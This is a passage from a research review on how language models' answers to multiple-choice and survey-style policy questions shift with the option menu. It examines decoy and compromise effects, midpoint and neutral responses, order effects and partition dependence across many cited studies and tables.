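- Qwen3.5-4B-Base reads the whole list in its prompt. Adding an option changed its odds by a factor of between 2 and 3.

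The contrast fits the earlier explanation that a language model's scores depend on the whole prompt. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option also removed the dependence. But picking the option with the highest "yes" score then gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often, so showing the alternatives together helped the model answer correctly.

The nearest evidence on political surveys comes from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which put questions from the World Values Survey to language models. Its example is the question "How important is family in your life?" When the answers include "not at all important", a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". When that answer is removed, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The odds between the two remaining answers would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1, even though the deleted answer had attracted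 very little probability.

In reverse, this comparison shows the effect of adding an extreme option. When the extreme answer was added, its neighbour, "not very important", lost ground to the answer at the far end of the scale. A compromise effect would have helped the neighbour. One example on a question where nearly everyone agrees is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the pattern from hiring will appear in surveys.

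### Do the effects shrink as models improve?

Early comparisons suggest that these effects are stronger in newer models. GPT-4 had larger average decoy effects and a stronger compromise effect than GPT-3.5. Liu and He found that larger and newer models were better at telling good medical information from bad, but also more likely to rate misinformation higher when a decoy was present. Repeated rows in their table weaken that comparison.

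Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested a broader range. They offered twelve models two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk, then added a third that was worse than both. That isn't a proper decoy, which has to be worse than only one of the originals, but it does test independence. Their score is

score = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

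where D is the change in the log of the odds between the original two portfolios. A score of 1 means that the odds stayed the same. If they tripled, or fell to a third, the score is 0.5. Five developers had at least two models in the test. The table pairs a smaller and a larger model from each, and leaves out a third Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which scored 0.802:

| Developer | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
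|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 |
| Google | Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | GPT-4o | 0.301 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 |

The larger model scored worse in four of the five pairs and tied in the fifth. Gemma 4's score corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds.

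A model can score badly and still make the same choices. If the odds in favour of one portfolio fall from 1,500 to 1 to 100 to 1, the model still picks it 99% of the time. Starting from even odds, a fifteenfold increase would raise the chance of picking a portfolio from 50% to 94%. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable but the strength of their preferences was not. Larger models may score worse partly because they have stronger preferences, which leaves more room for the odds to move. Among the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read, the three that responded least to differences in return and risk also had the three best independence scores.

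Weak models can also look consistent because they ignore what the options offer. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to choose between two hotel rooms that differed in features such as price, floor and view. Several small models consistently took the first room whatever it offered, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best score in the table above. A model that does this can't fall for a decoy, because it would have to notice that one option is a worse version of another. The effects may therefore grow as models first become able to compare options, but whether they shrink later is an open question.

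All twelve models in the investment test answered immediately, with a single letter. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first, might behave differently. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models obeyed basic rules of rational choice more often with reasoning switched on. Under one of those rules, called independence, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical. This rule differs from independence of irrelevant alternatives, because a model could follow it perfectly and still switch its preference between A and B when a third option is added.

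*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), however, found that reasoning models were no less biased than matched versions that don't reason, on six biases such as anchoring and framing. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias either. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found less bias in larger models, with reductions of up to 39.5%. Both studies concern biases in general, and the first didn't test decoys.

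The most relevant study of recent models, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, buy groceries in a simulated online shop. The shop sometimes preselected a product or used social influence to promote one. With more reasoning, the models followed the preselected default less, a change that came mainly from the larger models. They also followed social influence more, mainly because the smaller models did. Halimeh and colleagues also report that Bösch (2025) found the decoy effect in shopping agents of this kind.

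Together, these studies don't support the claim that decoy and compromise effects disappear in more capable models. None of them measures either effect in the same model with reasoning on and off. In the shopping results, reasoning weakened one influence and strengthened another, so it is risky to guess how it would change a compromise effect. Working through the options one by one might weaken the effect by showing that an option's middle position is irrelevant, or strengthen it by supplying a good-sounding reason to choose the middle option, as longer deliberation seems to do for people.

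### From job candidates to policies

Political tests of language models tend to offer only two options, so they usually can't show how adding a third would affect a model's choice. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), researchers had nine models replay 39,820 policy choices from 1,991 people in Chile, and ran smaller versions in France and Brazil. Every choice was between two options. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses 450 American policy questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer.

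A model's choices on policy questions should also depend somewhat on which options are listed, since its scores depend on the whole prompt whatever the subject. The direction of the effect is much less certain. The hiring results suggest that adding a $22 option would make a model more likely to choose $17, while the customer messages and the question about family suggest that it would make the model less likely to do so.

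The hiring prompt also named the two attributes that mattered and gave them equal weight, which made the choice close. Hotel rooms have agreed attributes too, and nearly everyone prefers a lower price. A question about the minimum wage, by contrast, usually states only the amount, so the model has to supply the consequences for pay, jobs and prices, and people disagree about both their size and their importance. If a model already strongly favours $12 over $17, adding a third option may have little visible effect, because tripling the odds of choosing an option raises its probability from 50% to 75%, but from 3% only to about 8%. An effect is therefore most likely to show between policies the model otherwise chooses about equally often.

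Decoy effects should carry over to policy menus less well than compromise effects, because there are few real proposals that everyone considers worse than another. The results for the line of three candidates with nine years each are therefore a better guide to policy menus than the decoy results, even though they were a small part of the experiment.

Another difference is that developers train chatbots to handle politics with care, which may change how they respond to a set of policy options. *Polistemics* (2026), which tested models as go-betweens for political information, found that they seemed to pull political language towards a neutral register. The parties furthest from that register lost the most of their original rhetoric. A model with this habit might choose the middle policy more often than the middle job candidate. It might also decline to choose, or give a fixed "safe" answer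 regardless of which options are added. Asking the model to explain its choice may not help. In *Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence* (2026), models sometimes said that they were neutral or had discounted a cue in the prompt, but their choices shifted anyway.

Models may be unwilling to choose an extreme policy, a problem that doesn't arise with extreme calculators. *POW* (2025) used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on economic and social views, to find the most extreme positions that 28 models would express. If an added policy lies outside a model's range, the model will probably never choose it, but the policy could still make its neighbour look moderate, as unavailable options do for people. It could also make the whole question look more contentious and trigger a refusal. Adding a $50 minimum wage to the menu may therefore produce a different result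 from adding $22, even though $17 is the middle option in both cases.

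## Do models choose the midpoint when a scale offers one?

When a rating scale has a neutral category, a model can give a valid answer without taking a position. Most models choose that category at least some of the time, but the rate varies too much by model and question format for a single figure to be representative. It is also unclear what a midpoint response means, a problem survey researchers have long had with human respondents.

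### What people mean by "neither agree nor disagree"

People can choose the midpoint of a scale for different reasons, and the results don't show which. Suppose three people answer "neither agree nor disagree" to the statement "the minimum wage should rise to $17". One has weighed the arguments and finds them about equal, another has no idea what the right wage is, and the third leans towards agreeing but doesn't want to do the thinking a definite answer takes.

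Researchers usually studied midpoints by giving some people a scale with a midpoint and others a scale without one. These experiments show that a midpoint changes the results, but not which version is more accurate. Sturgis (2012), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, instead asked people who had chosen the midpoint a follow-up question to find out whether they held a neutral view or had no opinion. The vast majority had no opinion. Sturgis calls their answers "face-saving don't knows", and reclassifying them as "don't know" significantly changed the survey's conclusions.

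The tendency was strongest among people who expressed more interest in the topic. Laziness is a hard way to explain this, since interested people should be the most willing to think about the question. They may also find it more embarrassing to admit having no view. A tester could ask a model the same follow-up question, but the answer would be weaker evidence, because a model's self-description is sometimes neutral even as its choices shift.

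People may also read the middle of a scale as the normal answer and place themselves relative to it, which researchers call the "middle means typical" heuristic. *Examining the Link between the 'Middle Means Typical' Heuristic and Answer Behavior* (Stefkovics and Höhne, 2024) traces the evidence to a 2004 experiment by Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad. The experiment used a scale from "far too much" to "far too little", with "about the right amount" in the middle. When "don't know" and "no opinion" were listed directly below these options, the centre of the printed list moved down to "too little", and people's answers shifted in the same direction.

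Later studies have mostly found little effect. An eye-tracking replication in Germany gave mixed results. Stefkovics and Höhne ran an experiment with 4,679 Germans and found that separating "don't know" from the other answers with a gap made almost no difference. But their scales had only one such extra option, so the list without a gap had six lines, with no answer at the exact centre to attract respondents.

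A much larger difference appeared between two versions of the scale. One had "it depends" at its centre and the other had "neither/nor". These are the midpoint shares when no gap separated "don't know":

| Statement | "It depends" | "Neither/nor" |
|---|---|---|
| I trust others easily | 30% | 16% |
| I have little artistic interest | 21% | 13% |
| I tend to criticise others | 41% | 25% |
| I have an active imagination | 23% | 14% |

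The gap can't be attributed entirely to the midpoint label, because the other answers also differed slightly in wording. The "neither/nor" scale ran between two opposites, while the other scale ran from a lot of something to none of it, so its centre meant a moderate amount. Still, the gap is large enough that comparing a model offered "it depends" with one offered "neutral" is risky.

### Adding a middle category to a model's scale

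Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran the most direct test on models in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey on subjects such as family, trust and democracy, and asked each question with and without a middle category. They removed the middle category from scales that already had one. For scales with an even number of answers, they had another model write a suitable middle, such as "neutral" between "rather important" and "not very important", and checked the result by hand.

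Other versions of the questions contained typos or paraphrases, reversed the order of the answers, dropped the "don't know" option or added a plea not to refuse. That made 12 versions in all. Models could reply only with the label of one answer. Each model answered each version 25 times, for a total of 9 × 62 × 12 × 25 = 167,400 interviews.

To measure the pull of the middle, Rupprecht and colleagues calculated how far a model's average answer lay from the centre of the scale, and how that distance differed between the versions with and without a middle category. A negative figure means that the answers were closer to the centre when the category was there:

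| Model | 2 or 3 answers | 4 or 5 answers | 10 or 11 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.28 | −0.22 | −1.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33 | −0.47 | −1.11 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.02 | −0.28 | −1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.50 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.42 | −0.23 | −2.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.05 | −0.28 | +0.39 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | +0.30 | −0.26 | +1.60 |
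| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.16 | −0.53 | +0.78 |

All nine models moved towards the centre when a four-point scale became a five-point one. Rupprecht and colleagues found that on shorter and longer scales the larger models (Llama 70B, Gemini and Mistral) still moved consistently, while the smaller ones reacted inconsistently or not at all. But the role of size is less clear than that suggests, because Mistral 7B is no larger than Qwen 7B, and two other small models, Llama 8B and Yi, also moved towards the centre at every scale length. The four models that moved away from the centre at any length were all small.

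The figures are also hard to convert into a share of midpoint responses. If the answers are numbered from 1, "very important" is 1.5 points from the centre of a four-point scale and 2 points from the centre of a five-point scale. A model that ignored the new middle category would therefore be scored half a point further from the centre without changing its answer. Unless the scores correct for this, a model could score +0.3 despite a small move to the midpoint, and the negative figures would understate the move. However, a model with a truly neutral view has to pick a side when there is no middle category, so movement alone isn't evidence of bias.

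Rupprecht and colleagues also found that models chose the middle category more often than chance would predict, and the result became stronger as scales grew from three to five to eleven points. On the eleven-point scale, it held for every model except the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B.

Some of that growth comes from the benchmark, because random choice would put 33% of answers in the middle of a three-point scale, 20% on a five-point scale and 9% on an eleven-point scale. A model that chose the middle 25% of the time would fall below chance on the first scale and reach nearly three times chance on the last. Rupprecht and colleagues also describe the middle as the most common answer on the eleven-point scale. That would be stronger evidence, but a comparison with random choice can't establish it. The repeated runs add less evidence than they seem to, because on the longest scale with a middle category,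 five of the nine models gave the same answer to a question practically every time.

Removing the "don't know" option is a rough version of Sturgis's test. If a model avoids taking a position, it should move towards the centre of the scale when it can no longer say "don't know". The larger models hardly moved, while Qwen and Llama 8B showed a weak tendency in that direction. But on the original questions, Llama 70B had given no "don't know" or unusable answers, so it had none to replace, whereas Qwen had declined or failed to answer 40% of the time. The test is therefore mainly informative about the models that often declined, and it gives some support to the idea that they choose the midpoint in place of "don't know".

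All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions concern values and trust in institutions more than policy. The experiment shows that offering a middle category can shift a model's answers towards it, but its figures aren't reliable estimates for the models people use now.

### Separating the midpoint from the last line

In the same experiment, all nine models favoured whichever answer came last. Rupprecht and colleagues compared how often a model chose an answer such as "very important" when it was listed first and when it was listed last. Models chose the answer more often when it was last, with increases ranging from 5% to more than twentyfold, the largest for Llama 8B. Survey researchers call this a recency effect. People show it when an interviewer reads the answers aloud, but in written surveys they tend to favour the top of the list.

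Reversing the list also moved "don't know" from the last line to the first. Refusals and unusable answers then fell from 40% to 8% for Qwen and from 19% to 2% for Llama 8B. Some answers that looked like refusals to take a position may therefore have come from a tendency to choose the last line.

A recency effect can make a model look moderate when it isn't. A model that always chooses the last of five answers gives a 5 when the list runs from 1 to 5, and a 1 when the tester reverses the list. Its average across the two orders is 3, although it never chose the midpoint. The effect can also hide a preference for the midpoint by pulling answers towards one end.

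Averaging the two orders is a common correction, but *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) points out that it finds the right centre only if the order effect is equally strong in both directions, which a recency effect may not be. Reversal also leaves the midpoint of a five-point scale on the third line, so a model biased toward the third line and a model biased toward the word "neutral" would give the same answers in both orders. Shuffling the answers would tell them apart, though the scale would look strange. Counting the midpoint responses directly also helps, since an average can't distinguish them from extremes that cancel out.

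### Before and after chat training

An older experiment suggests that post-training makes models choose the middle category more often. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families 126 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys, each with and without its middle answer. People are expected to move to the mild answers on either side when the middle one is removed, so Tjuatja and colleagues measured how much the models shifted in the same way.

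Models trained on human ratings generally reacted less to changes in a question's wording or answers than base models, which have only learned to predict text. The exception was removing the middle option, which shifted all but one of the rating-trained models further toward the mild answers than it shifted the Llama 2 base models. Only answers that had been in the middle had to move, so the simplest explanation is that the rating-trained models had chosen the middle more often. But the difference could also reflect where the displaced answers went, and the comparison included no base version of the GPT-3.5 models.

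One question asks about the size of America's military, with "kept about as is" between "reduced somewhat" and "increased somewhat". This is a middle option rather than a midpoint response, and it is also current policy. A model that chose it might be avoiding the question or favouring the status quo.

### When models may answer "it depends"

The highest rates of neutral answers come from a test that gave models two ways to avoid choosing. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues asked 24 models which of two values should take priority when they conflict, for example truthfulness or privacy. The models could pick either value, call the two equally important, or say that it depends or they couldn't decide. Each model was asked 1,200 questions, covering every pair of 16 values in both orders and five wordings. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%.

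The lower end of that range is less striking given that two of the four answers were neutral, so a model picking letters at random would have given a neutral answer half the time. (The next section covers how the number of options on one side affects the answer.) The neutral answers were also always the last two on the list, even when the test reversed the order of the two values, so a bias towards later options would favour them. Neither problem plausibly explains a rate near 100%, but both make it hard to say how much of a rate of 60% or 70% reflects real neutrality.

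The models were less uniformly neutral on concrete questions. Mahajan and colleagues also gave them 3,000 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and allowed the same neutral answers. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose an action. Versions of Mistral 3 8B gave a neutral answer almost every time, and Gemma 3 4B called the two actions equal in about 70% of cases.

The test also provides the best evidence that neutral answers can carry information. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values by how often a model preferred each in the abstract questions, and again by its forced choices in the dilemmas. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose a value in every abstract question. It rose to about 0.7 when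 the model could answer neutrally and only its definite answers were counted.

If the model had given neutral answers at random, dropping those comparisons would have left less data for the ranking without improving it. The improvement suggests that the model was neutral mostly where its preference was weak, and that forced choice had turned those weak preferences into noise. This supports interpreting the neutral answers as indecision, at least for the models that improved. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, many made so few definite choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

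These conflicts between values lack the details that a policy question supplies. Whether truthfulness should outrank privacy depends on the case, so "it depends" is a reasonable answer. "The minimum wage should rise to $17" names an amount that a voter or legislator eventually has to accept or reject. A model that is neutral about nearly every pair of values might therefore be much less neutral about policies, or it might be more neutral because the subject is political.

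### Current models on policy questions

Nobody appears to have published how often 2026 models choose the midpoint on policy questions. The closest evidence comes from a study that didn't use a scale, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write essays, speeches, letters and other texts about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's election in September. There were 77 writing tasks for each proposal. Another model then classified each text as supportive, opposed, neutral or a refusal.

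The table shows how many of the 107 proposals drew the same kind of text in at least half of the tasks:

| Model | Mostly neutral text | Mostly supportive text | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 48 |

On identical proposals and tasks, OpenAI's model was mostly neutral on 77 issues and xAI's on 9. This is strong evidence against any general claim that language models default to neutrality on policy. Users could also easily override the neutral default. OpenAI's model complied on average 83% of the time when the prompt explicitly asked for a text in favour of a proposal, and 98% of the time when it asked for one against.

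The exact counts should be read with some caution because the neutral category included unclear and purely descriptive texts as well as balanced ones, and people had not yet finished checking the sorting. The supposedly neutral prompts could also lean towards support, since one example asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". This may help explain why no model mostly opposed any of the proposals. OpenAI's model often produced balanced texts despite this lean, which makes those texts more notable.

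Averages would have been misleading here too. Grok's average position on introducing a third legal gender was −0.46 on a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (supportive), which is fairly close to the centre. But only 25 of the 74 texts were neutral, while 37 were opposed and 12 were supportive.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026), by Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, used five-point scales. It gave ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, questions from British, American and Australian election surveys. Its main results are average positions, so they don't show how often a model chose the midpoint, but they do show whether positions changed with the wording. Changes such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" reversed the side a model supported in 24% of multiple-choice comparisons for the seven open-weight models, 21% for GPT-6 Luna and under 1% for Claude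 Haiku 5.5.

A low rate of changing sides can mean either that a model has firm views or that it always chooses the midpoint. Always choosing the midpoint is also a problem for tests of even-handedness. Answers on the scale were only a moderate guide to what a model would write. For the open-weight models, multiple-choice and free-text answers fell on the same side in 71% of cases.

Neutral answers may be especially likely to change with the prompt. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested how models react to politicians' posts on social media and found that few neutral or uncertain answers persisted when the prompting method changed. A model with a settled neutral view should stay neutral however the tester asks. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), models rarely took a stance on plain political statements but were more forthcoming in a longer role play. Most argued both sides and eventually settled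 on a compromise, with Grok and sometimes Gemini as exceptions. A model that avoids taking a stance on a statement may therefore choose a moderate policy once it has to decide, which is a possible link between midpoint responses and the middle option. This evidence is only suggestive, since a compromise in a role play needn't be the middle option on a list.

### Neutrality, indecision or habit?

A model that picks a neutral option may still lean to one side. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "prefer not to answer" to questions that test for social bias. Models used the new option, but adding it rarely shifted the measured preference between groups by more than five percentage points. How often a model abstained was also only weakly related to how lopsided its remaining answers were. If policy questions work the same way, a high midpoint rate would show that a model often avoids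 taking sides, but the model could still favor one.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, measured avoidance separately from political leaning. They had models respond freely to 105 political statements and sorted the responses into four levels of agreement plus "prefer not to answer". They first estimated how likely a model was to avoid a statement, then which way it leaned when it answered. The unmodified models, GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama, often avoided political positions and showed less partisan lean than earlier tests had reported. The researchers deliberately left out a neutral category, arguing that people use it ambiguously and that offering "maybe" is different from letting a respondent decline.

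The value rankings support the idea that models choose the midpoint because they are undecided, but the older evidence is less favourable. If the idea is right, changes to a question should affect a model most when its answers are already spread over several options. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for this relationship across all their changes, including removing the middle category. They found none in seven of their nine models and only a weak one in the other two.

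Central tendency, a respondent's habit of answering near the centre of a scale whatever the question, is easiest to see outside politics. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models did this when scoring other models' work. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees. Each simulated employee's answers were less spread out than a real employee's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19. Central tendency would produce this narrower spread, but so could answers clustered elsewhere on the scale. Telling the models to avoid bias, or showing them real people's answers, didn't make them match the employees.

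In other tests, some models' answers clustered away from the midpoint. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), two models predicted how viewers had rated videos. Qwen's predictions clustered near the midpoint, but Gemini's were too low, averaging 2.66 against the viewers' 3.51. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that both models it studied favoured one answer when simulating survey respondents. That answer took about 46% of the simulated responses, compared with 30% for people. On one question the favoured answer was on the positive side of the scale: GPT-5 mini chose "quite interested" 89% of the time, compared with 33% for people.

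A habit of choosing the middle also does not easily explain the policy results. Given the same Swedish proposals, one model wrote mostly neutral text and another wrote mostly supportive text. In *PoliticsBench*, models that were noncommittal on many topics still agreed with one another on free speech. A model that always answered at the centre would have been noncommittal there too. These results fit selective avoidance better, in which models take a side on some political subjects and hold back on others. Developers seem to differ in how many subjects they treat as ones to avoid.

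A midpoint response to a policy question is therefore best read as a model declining to take a side in that format. It should be called neutral only if the model's position stays the same when the question is reworded, the answer options are shuffled, or the model responds in free text. It is easier to test whether the model chooses the midpoint out of habit, by adding statements that almost everyone rejects, such as support for a minimum wage of $500 an hour. A model that is unsure about $17 should still disagree with $500, unless it chooses the midpoint out of habit.

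## How do the number and grouping of options change the answer?

A poll can cover wages above $15 an hour with one option, "over $15", or with two, "over $15, up to $20" and "over $20". Both versions cover the same wages, but the choice between them can affect how many people appear to want more than $15. This is called partition dependence, in which the share a position receives changes with the number of separate options that cover it. Unlike a compromise or decoy effect, it doesn't require adding a new policy to the choices.

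The two wage polls described at the start may be an example. Rasmussen offered more levels below $15 than Civiqs did, which could explain why it found less support for $15 or more, though the polls differ in other ways.

### Why the side with more options gains

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people asked to assign probabilities to a list of events leaned towards equal probabilities for whichever events were listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start with an "ignorance prior", which gives each listed event the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

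Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found a similar pattern when people divided money or chose several things to eat. Business students chose different snacks when a menu listed "cookies", "crackers" and "fruits and vegetables" than when it listed "cookies and crackers", "fruits" and "vegetables". In the experiment closest to policy, graduate students said how a university should divide financial aid among income brackets. As Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) recount in *Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories*, the students' answers depended on where the researchers had arbitrarily drawn the brackets.

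Grouping doesn't always have this effect. Zax, Bass and colleagues repeated another of these experiments, with 300 participants picking sweets from several bowls. They found no clear sign that grouping the sweets into bowls affected people's choices, though they don't dispute partition dependence in general.

The options people have in mind can also differ from the printed list. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* discusses the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of two outcomes, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, may start from a probability of 1/2, while someone who compares all seven days may start from 1/7. A voter who reads four wage levels might see only two options, a raise and no raise.

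An older explanation is support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is support. Describing the parts of A separately can bring more evidence to mind, so s(A) may be less than s(A1) + s(A2). Suppose people are judging where Congress will set the next minimum wage, and "$15 or less" and "over $15" each have a support of 10. If "over $15, up to $20" has a support of 7 and "over $20" has 6, splitting the upper side raises its probability from 50% to 13/23, or 57%.

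If people start by giving each option an equal share, splitting one option into several should raise its combined share, even if the separate descriptions bring nothing new to mind. Fox and Clemen tested several other explanations, including that a longer list reminds people of things they had forgotten, and found that these couldn't fully account for their results.

Random error is another possibility, which *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) develops. Suppose someone estimates a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads each case with probability d. An event with true probability P then gets an average estimate of

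(1 − 2d) × P + d

Every event on the list receives the extra d, so splitting an event into n parts raises the total by (n − 1) × d. With d at 5%, the estimates for four parts add up to 15 points more than the estimate for the whole. Estimates for an event and its opposite still add up to 100% on average, as people's estimates do. Models may behave similarly. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' repeated estimates varied most towards the middle of the probability scale, a pattern that one theory of noisy human judgment also predicts.

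Splitting a group of options more finely can also give people information. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (Menon, Zhang and Perrault, 2020) mentions earlier work by Tannenbaum and colleagues, who argued that people may take extra subdivisions as a sign that a group of options is popular. A voter who sees three options above $15 and one below it might reasonably infer that most of the debate is about wages above $15.

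### How large the shift could be

A simple formula combines equal shares with a chooser's own view:

share = (1 − w) × (fraction of the options on that side) + w × (underlying view)

The weight w runs from 0, where only the number of options matters, to 1, where it doesn't matter at all. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model of this form for probability judgments. If a chooser holds a side at 50%, that side has three of the four options and w is 0.6, its share is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60%. The table shows the same side under other menus and weights:

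| Options on that side | w = 1 | w = 0.6 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 50% | 60% | 75% |

With w at 0.6, the person who writes the menu can turn a 40–60 defeat into a 60–40 victory without changing anyone's mind.

The formula can't use the same weight for every question. With w at 0.6, a chooser would give at least 30% to any side with three of the four options, even a side they completely reject. But models often give the same answer on every run, which suggests that none of the probability is being split equally among the options. The weight on equal shares must therefore shrink as views get stronger, which fits Fox and Clemen's finding about knowledge.

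Most of the human evidence also concerns probabilities and budgets, which people can divide among several options, whereas a voter may have to pick only one wage. Partition dependence may be easier to see in a model than in a single voter, because a model can spread its probabilities over several options and its answers can vary over many runs.

### Splitting one side also moves the middle

When a tester splits one side of a menu, the middle option moves towards that side. A chooser who gives every option an equal share and a chooser who always takes the middle option can therefore both seem to favour the side with more options. A menu that adds options without moving the middle can tell them apart. These three menus all cover every possible wage:

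- Base menu: under $15; $15 to $20; over $20
- Low side split: under $8; $8 to $11.99; $12 to $14.99; $15 to $20; over $20
- Both ends split: under $12; $12 to $14.99; $15 to $20; $20.01 to $25; over $25

| Menu | Middle option | Equal shares: under $15 | Equal shares: $15 to $20 | Always middle: under $15 | Always middle: $15 to $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base menu | $15 to $20 | 33% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
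| Low side split | $12 to $14.99 | 60% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Both ends split | $15 to $20 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 100% |

Splitting the range below $15 into smaller ranges raises the share of answers under $15, both for a chooser that always takes the middle option and for one that picks every option equally often. Splitting the ranges at both ends doesn't change the first chooser's answer, but it cuts the second's support for $15 to $20 from 33% to 20%. A chooser with a fixed view gives the same totals on all three menus. Ranges work better here than single amounts because adding $10 to a list of single wages would give supporters of $10 a good reason to switch, so their answers could change even if their views hadn't.

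A model could have some of each habit. Suppose it puts weight a on equal shares, weight b on the middle option and the rest on its own view. Its support for $15 to $20 is then:

- Base menu: a/3 + b + the part from its own view
- Low side split: a/5 + the part from its own view
- Both ends split: a/5 + b + the part from its own view

The "both ends split" result minus the "low side split" result is b, and the base result minus the "both ends split" result is 2a/15. If the shares are 55% for the base menu, 31% for "low side split" and 51% for "both ends split", then b is 20% and a is 30%. But the estimate of a depends on a difference of only four percentage points, and a tester would need roughly 1,250 independent answers per menu for that difference to be twice its standard error. The calculation also assumes that the weights stay the same across menus and that the model takes no information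 from how the wages are divided.

### Equal shares on census questions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that some models spread their answers almost equally across the options. They asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey on matters such as sex, income and health insurance. They measured the probability each model gave to each answer's letter and found a bias towards "A" in every model, strongest in the small ones. To cancel out such biases, they shuffled the answers into many orders and averaged the results.

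After this correction, the base models' answers were almost uniform, regardless of the question or the model's size. For example, most Americans answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, but the base models' averages were close to an even split. Models trained further to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but they didn't generally come closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

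A model that chooses uniformly among the options shows full partition dependence, which corresponds to a w of 0. A side with one of two options gets 50% of the answers, and a side with three of four gets 75%. If a tester shuffles the four options, a model that always answers "A" also gives the larger side 75% on average, because one of that side's three options is labelled A in three quarters of the orders. Shuffling therefore stops a letter bias from favouring a particular option, but the side with more options still has an advantage.

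A model that picks every option equally often can also look moderate. If it splits its answers evenly between $7.25, $12, $17 and $22, they average $14.56, close to the centre of the menu, although the model has no preference for the centre. A similar effect may have influenced earlier research. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) found that base models' answers to opinion polls matched those of moderates best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that moderates' answers were also the most evenly spread of any ideological group in those polls.

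They didn't split any options, so full partition dependence is an inference from their results. The census also asks for personal facts, such as income and health insurance, that a model doesn't have. Giving each option an equal share is sensible for a respondent with no information, but a policy question at least gives the model something to have a view about. The instruction-trained models, which are closer to what people use, also spread their answers less evenly than the base models did.

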